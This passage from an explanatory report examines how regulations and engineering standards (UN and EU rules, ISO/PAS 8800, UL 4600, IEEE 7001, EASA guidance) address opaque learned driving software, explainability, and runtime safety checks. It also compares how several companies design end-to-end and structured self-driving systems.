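| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Type approval | No riskier than a human-driven vehicle in a comparable service | In force, with amendments up to March 2026 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Type approval | Competent and careful driver | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Left to each country | Competent and careful driver | Adopted, awaiting national decisions |
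| UK Act | Government authorisation | Careful and competent driver | Draft principles published |
| US federal rules | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle under general standards | None specific to automated driving | Renewal of crash reporting requested |

### Artificial intelligence in the UN papers

The main duties in the UN rules are the same for a hand-written planner and an end-to-end network. Sidley reads the draft as requiring no particular technology, and neither Sidley nor UN News describes a duty to explain why the software made a particular decision.

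The draft did contain a statement about artificial intelligence. In December 2025, a month before the drafting group approved the text, the associations of car manufacturers and parts suppliers submitted a paper to clarify that statement, CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025). In the minutes of the approval meeting, national delegations praised the work and looked forward to its use, but none of their recorded statements mentions AI.

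Governments had discussed AI in vehicles for years without agreeing how firm their guidance should be. Experts began work in December 2020 and drafted a resolution. Germany wanted its definitions to have official status, and manufacturers wanted the document endorsed. Canada and the European Commission thought endorsement unnecessary for a text that would keep changing. The draft became UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). Its recommendations include assessing AI systems before deployment and requiring a new certification for any AI update that significantly changes an approved function. The recommendations in UNECE's summary don't include explaining an AI system's decisions.

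Approval authorities also faced a black-box problem. In March 2025 the UK and Germany proposed a UN working group on AI, because manufacturers were bringing them vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions. According to the proposal, summarised in UNECE's *AI* (2025), authorities and their technical services "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes". An inspector can ask a company how it chose its training footage and tested the finished network, but has no agreed basis for judging the answers. Agreeing on one is more manageable than interpreting a network's weights, and is necessary before an audit of a safety management system can give much assurance about learned software.

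WP.29 set up the group and gave it a one-year plan to review existing standards and write guidance on good practice. The plan proved too ambitious, and WP.29 revised it in March 2026. Sweden's representative pointed out then that someone would still have to clarify how authorities should assess AI. Three months later, WP.29 adopted rules under which those authorities judge safety cases for vehicles that may run largely on AI.

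In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that each manufacturer have an AI management system covering its data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring, and that authorities inspect that system. The plan would avoid special tests for AI and new approvals each time a company updated a model. Skipping new approvals would be risky, because retraining can damage something that used to work. The 2024 recommendations would have authorities check significant updates themselves. If they don't, they have to be very sure of the company's own checks. Governments are still collecting proposals like the Dutch one for the next round of work, according to GlobalAutoRegs' listing of papers from October 2026.

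UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) would provide more detailed guidance. It went through nearly 60 requests for changes at one meeting in July, and governments may adopt the result in March 2027. It can help authorities agree on what counts as good evidence. But UNECE described the May draft as explaining the rules without adding obligations, so the guidance can't create a duty to explain a network's decisions.

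### Where the black-box objection left a trace

The regulators' written reasons mostly don't support reading these requirements as a reply to people who demanded explanations. The preamble to the EU regulation says that manufacturers must supply safety documentation because of "the complexity of automated driving systems", a reason that could apply to any large program. The link to opacity is Eriksson's interpretation. It's reasonable, since the measures help with software that nobody can read, but it doesn't establish why officials chose them.

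Safety cases also predate the black-box objection. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Regulators adopted the method for driving partly because it suits technology that changes faster than the rules.

It is less clear whether concern about opacity influenced the data recorder rules. In 2020 the ITU group asked the UN to require recorders to store more data, and the later requirement for readable, standard data is close to what the group wanted. But work on the recorder had already begun, and the papers on the 2026 rules don't credit the group. The British and German proposal on AI is better evidence that opacity influenced regulators, though it records what officials needed for their audits rather than what the public had asked for.

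The clearest link came after the vote, in October 2026, when Japan presented a paper on end-to-end systems to the UN drafting group and named their "black-box nature" as a concern. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, outsiders can see little of how such a system decides, a failure can be difficult to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the root cause of a crash. Japan also listed advantages, such as more flexible responses to traffic and less need for expensive detailed maps. It proposed that governments identify the problems, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then amend the rules if necessary. This suggests that the June texts did not already contain such requirements.

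End-to-end systems are now on the work list for the second phase, which is due to begin with a meeting in The Hague in December 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the first draft amendments should be ready by January 2028 and the final ones by January 2029. Under the group's terms of reference, its proposals must be technology-neutral, which makes it awkward to write a rule for one kind of network. A requirement that every manufacturer be able to reproduce a failure from stored data, whatever kind of software it uses, would meet two of Japan's three concerns and be more likely to be agreed.

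## What engineering standards ask of learned driving software

Engineers who write a safety case for a learned driving system get most of their guidance from standards. Committees of companies, researchers and officials write these standards, and companies usually follow them voluntarily unless a law or a customer's contract requires it. In 2021, Omeiza and colleagues knew of no explainability standard for autonomous driving. Committees have since written standards for learned software in cars, but these mostly require evidence about data, tests and known limits.

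### Failures without a fault

The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. It requires the manufacturer to argue that the car is safe. *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) misreads the standard as requiring a self-driving car itself to give intelligible reasons for the safety of its decisions.

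Pomerleau's network had no malfunction when it reached the bridge. Every part worked as he had built it, and the vehicle swerved anyway. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind. Engineers have to look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness in the design into dangerous behaviour. They sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether they are hazardous:

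| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A road with grass on the left | A bridge, after Pomerleau's ride in 1991 |
| Unknown | An untested road surface that the network handles well | A bridge, before that ride |

ISO 21448 requires the company to reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones until it can argue that few remain. It doesn't require an explanation of the network, but one can speed up the search, as a saliency map might have done for Pomerleau.

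### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and a PAS is a specification that it can publish faster than a full standard. For a network that detects pedestrians, the work might go like this:

1. Engineers turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the network, such as detecting a pedestrian 40 metres away in rain at dusk.
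2. They specify the training and test data, check them for gaps such as missing wheelchair users, and keep them up to date.
3. They test the network by itself and then as part of the larger system, in simulation and physically.
4. They analyse the errors they find and look for the causes.
5. They assemble the results into an argument that the network is safe enough.
6. Once the cars are on the road, they collect data, reconsider the argument, and test the network again if they retrain it.

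The document contains few numbers. According to ISO, AI has too many uses and changes too fast for anyone to write detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. *What's Really Different with AI?*, a paper on safety engineering for automated driving, describes the document as addressing AI's difficulties through process guidelines, including monitoring throughout the system's life.

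*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. The paper says this hasn't been done for level 3 cars. The gap is serious because the EU's indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour doesn't specify how often a detector may miss a pedestrian. The tracker can compensate if the detector misses her in one picture out of 30, but 30 misses in a row could be fatal.

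*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the measures in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for vehicles that use language models. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which means making a system pursue what people actually want. ISO is now preparing a series of full standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*.

### Explainability in the annexes

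Annex D of ISO/PAS 8800 lists explainability among the safety-related properties of AI systems, according to Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*. Annex G, in ISO's draft of August 2024, includes saliency maps and "interpretable latent features", meaning internal quantities that a person can read. Both annexes are informative, which means they offer guidance but don't bind a company that claims to follow the document.

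Priyadershi and colleagues argue that some of the binding clauses require explanations anyway. Engineers must analyse how a triggering condition leads to an error in the network and then to dangerous behaviour. The researchers derived 19 criteria from ISO/PAS 8800, the two older ISO standards and a guide from the University of York, then judged whether six kinds of explanation could meet each criterion even in principle.

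GradCAM, a common way to draw saliency maps, failed 14 of the 19. A structural causal model, a diagram of arrows showing what affects what and by how much, failed none. The results differ because a map or a ranked list can show that brightness mattered but cannot represent a chain from glare to a missed car to a late stop.

The researchers work for Nvidia and did the scoring themselves. They also chose a strict reading of "cause", and acknowledge that other readings would be less favourable to causal models. Their trial shows that an explanation can take the right form and still be wrong. They altered the pictures from 1,996 driving clips in seven ways, such as adding fog or darkness, and fitted a causal model to the changes in a driving model's path. At their main statistical threshold, the causal model linked only three of the alterations to the path. A simple comparison of the path with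 and without each alteration found an effect for all seven.

In the trial cases where a disturbance moved the path furthest, some part of the model's stated action or reason changed only 48.4% of the time. An engineer who relied on the text to notice trouble would have missed about half of those cases.

The main text of ISO/PAS 8800 does not require a company to explain every decision its car makes. In 2025 ISO/IEC published a separate specification on explainability, TS 6254, but it covers AI in general.

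### UL 4600 and the argument for safety

UL, an American safety organisation, published UL 4600 in April 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The standard governs the safety case for a vehicle and lists topics that a company must consider when writing one. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman, an engineer who contributed much of the text, said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

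The scope of the standard's current edition (UL, 2023) includes misleading sensor data, inaccurate simulations, and incomplete or biased training data. A company can exclude a difficult condition from its car's permitted operation, but it must then argue that the exclusion is safe. UL gives the example of a car that isn't meant to drive in snow. Since the forecast may be wrong, the company must show that the car can stop in its lane if snow falls, and that this will happen rarely enough to be acceptable. To exclude bridges under this standard, Pomerleau would have needed evidence that the vehicle would never come to one, or would stop safely if it did.

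UL Standards & Engagement points out that the standard sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk. It also doesn't favour any technology, so a company may use an end-to-end network if it can justify the network's safety. An independent assessor must review the safety case but may work for the same company, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. The assessor mainly checks that the case is complete and that each claim is linked to its evidence, so the review would catch a missing topic more reliably than a bad argument.

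UL 4600's scope doesn't mention explanations of individual decisions. It also excludes how well a human can supervise the car or take over from it, even though a supervising driver is the person most likely to need an explanation while the car is moving.

### IEEE 7001's levels of transparency

IEEE, an engineers' association, took a different approach with IEEE 7001, a standard devoted to the transparency of autonomous systems. Alan Winfield, who had proposed the ethical black box, chaired the group that wrote it. IEEE 7001 has separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts, each running from 0 to 5. The working group described the scale for users in 2021 roughly as follows:

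| Level | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | |
| 1 | Written information on how the system works, with example situations | A manual |
| 2 | Interactive training | A simulator in which the owner practises |
| 3 | A short explanation, on request, of what the system just did | "Why did you brake?" |
| 4 | A short explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation | "What would you do if the cyclist waited?" |
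| 5 | A continuous explanation adapted to the user and the situation | A commentary that becomes more detailed when the user seems confused |

The standard doesn't set the level a car must reach. A city could, for example, require level 3 for robotaxi passengers and a higher level for investigators. This is useful because the buyer then has to decide who needs an explanation and for what purpose.

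A high level doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Alexa's "why did you do that?" feature looks like level 3, yet it left the German households more confused. IEEE's definition of transparency requires honest information about the causes of an action, but a passenger can't tell from a car's level whether its explanations meet that requirement. Level 5 also isn't always better than level 3, because a running commentary can distract a driver or wake a passenger.

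### Explainability as an objective in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, has gone further than the car standards by naming explainability as an objective. Its most detailed guidance on machine learning, a 2024 concept paper, distinguishes two groups of people who need explanations.

Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need to understand how the system behaves. The company must identify these people, specify what each needs to know, and document the methods that provide it. It must also record enough data to explain the system's behaviour after a flight. Pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations while they work, and these must be clear, relevant, timely and valid, with a suitable amount of detail. Validity is especially important because a plausible but false reason would fail the objective.

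In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI, a non-binding document meant to turn this work into detailed specifications, and opened it for comment until February 2026. The 2024 paper covers only systems that assist a human or work with one. If software advises a pilot to divert to another airport, she has to decide whether to follow the advice, and knowing the reason for it helps her decide. A robotaxi has nobody in that position, so EASA's objectives for pilots are a better model for driver assistance than for driverless cars. Its objectives for engineers and investigators would suit both.

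### Checking a path without explaining it

Engineers can also make a network safer, without understanding it, by adding a separate program that rejects dangerous paths. The framework of Atakishiyev and colleagues has an end-to-end controller, a component that checks safety and compliance, and a component that produces explanations. This kind of check can work without the explanations. For example, the backup system that stopped Motional's car for the cyclist had no information about why the planner had chosen its path.

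Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driving chips and software, published the best-known set of rules for such a check in 2017, under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Omeiza and colleagues cite its inventors, Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, for the idea of using mathematical models to settle who was at fault in a crash. One rule gives the minimum safe distance to the car in front:

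d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes t seconds to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at b or more, while the car in front brakes at B or less. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second (about 45 miles an hour), the response takes half a second, a is 3 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. During the response, the car behind covers 10.4 metres and speeds up to 21.5 metres per second. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 25 metres, so the minimum distance is

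10.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

A checking program can compare this distance with the actual gap many times a second and brake if the gap is too small. If the car keeps the distance and every assumption holds, it can't run into the back of the car in front, whatever the network proposes. The formula doesn't stop another driver from hitting it from behind. Mobileye's other rules cover side gaps, right of way and hidden road users. Together, the rules aim to ensure that the car never causes a crash, though it could still be involved in one.

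### What the formula assumes

The result depends heavily on the braking rates. If the car behind could also be relied on to brake at 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance would fall from 43 metres to 14. On ice, it might not reach 4 metres per second squared, and then 43 metres would be too short. IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the assumptions to consider in models of this kind but leaves others to set the values. With a readable formula, a regulator can at least argue about those values openly.

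The formula also assumes that the car has measured the distance and speeds correctly. If the car in front is travelling at 18 metres per second but the software estimates 20, the true minimum distance is about 48 metres, so a car that stays 43 metres behind is about five metres too close. If the software misses the other car, it has no distance to check. In Tempe, Uber's software detected Herzberg but predicted the wrong path for her, and a rule that relied on that prediction would also have failed.

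A check is therefore worth most when it has its own way of seeing the road. Suppose a network chooses a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours and the check misses one in 1,000 of these. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once in

10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million hours

But if low sun dazzles the camera that both rely on, the check might miss one dangerous path in ten, which would let one through every 100,000 hours. For this reason, Mobileye has developed one system that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

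*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar monitor for AI components in general. Engineers write the safety goals as formal rules. While the AI runs, the monitor checks its behaviour against these rules and logs the results. The paper presents this as a way to satisfy ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. After a crash, the log could show which rule the AI had broken, but not why.

### Four companies and the end-to-end design

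The companies that build driving software disagree about how much of it a person should be able to inspect. In an October 2024 presentation, Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and its chief technology officer, Shalev-Shwartz, argued against a purely end-to-end design. They favoured what they call a compound system, in which engineers connect several learned parts and keep some structure between them. They pointed out that human drivers make some mistakes very often, such as rolling through stop signs, so a network that imitates them will learn the mistakes. Engineers who wanted to avoid writing rules then have to filter the training data, which requires rules about which footage to keep. Nvidia's engineers did something like this in 2016 when they discarded footage of lane changes.

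Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, defended the end-to-end design in a conference talk and a post on X in October 2025. He argued that it is hard to define what perception should pass to planning without losing something important. In one example, a car could avoid a large puddle by briefly entering the oncoming lane. A programmer would struggle to write a rule for weighing the puddle against the risk of entering that lane, but human drivers make such judgments all the time. He also said engineers can inspect such a network, because it can be trained to output objects, road layout and even sentences alongside the path. These outputs help engineers find faults, but, as with the list entry for Molly, a correct output doesn't prove that the path depended on it.

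Wayve mainly argues that a learned system adapts to new places more easily than one built on hand-written rules and detailed maps. In 2025 the company reported that, with about 500 hours of additional American driving data, its software performed about as well in the United States as in Britain. Wayve measured this itself, and comparing the software with its own earlier performance doesn't show how safe it is.

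Waymo has explored both designs. In October 2024 its researchers published EMMA, an end-to-end model based on Google's Gemini. They acknowledged that it could process only a few images at a time, didn't use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power. In December 2025 the company described the system in its cars as between the two designs. Engineers can train the parts together, and the parts exchange learned numbers that nobody can read, but the system also produces a structured description of objects and roads. Waymo said this description helps it check the car's planned path and run large simulations.

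Each company recommends the design that suits its business. Mobileye sells to carmakers that want documented parts and has promoted its safety rules since 2017. Tesla has millions of cars with cameras and no lidar, so it has plenty of training footage and a reason to deny that it needs more sensors. Wayve wants to license one system to many carmakers, so it benefits if software transfers easily. Waymo has spent years on expensive sensors and maps. These interests don't make the companies' arguments wrong, but none of their statements includes a comparison that a rival or regulator could repeat.

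Their designs also differ less than one might expect from the argument. All four companies rely on large trained networks, and both Tesla's and Waymo's systems produce outputs that a person can read. The practical questions are whether the planner has to use those outputs and whether a separate program can overrule the planner. In January 2026 Nvidia described a car system that runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventional driving stack that acts as a safeguard. The buyer gets a check that people can inspect, but has to pay for a second system that can perceive the road by itself.

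### Whether inspectable designs drive worse

Nvidia's engineers gave up readable stages in 2016 because they expected a network trained as a whole to drive better. Later evidence suggests that driving well doesn't always require giving them up. In 2023 researchers at the University of Tübingen and elsewhere won a planning competition on the nuPlan benchmark with a system that drove mostly by hand-written rules. A learned planner called PLUTO narrowly beat those rules in 2024, with help from a hand-written step that checked its candidate paths.

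These results don't rebut Tesla's main argument, because the nuPlan benchmark gives every planner a ready-made list of objects and so can't measure what a car loses when perception reduces the scene to a list. UniAD, a 2023 research system from Shanghai, is more relevant. Its developers trained the whole system for planning but kept stages that track objects, map the road and predict movement. In their tests on recorded driving, it planned better with those stages than without them. This is evidence that readable stages can help a network learn, though recorded traffic doesn't respond to the car's mistakes.

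Waymo, the company with the best published safety record on real roads, uses a partly structured design. This shows that cars with such a design can drive well, but the record also reflects Waymo's sensors, maps, careful choice of cities and years of testing, so nobody can say how much the structure contributed.

Even a safety check that works has drawbacks. At 20 metres per second, a 43-metre gap is just over two seconds, long enough for other drivers to keep pulling into it. Engineers can shorten the gap by assuming stronger brakes, or make the check less sensitive, but either change removes some of the protection. Uber's one-second delay was a similar compromise. A company could measure the drawbacks by logging how often the check overrides the network, then replaying each case in simulation to see whether the car would have crashed without it.
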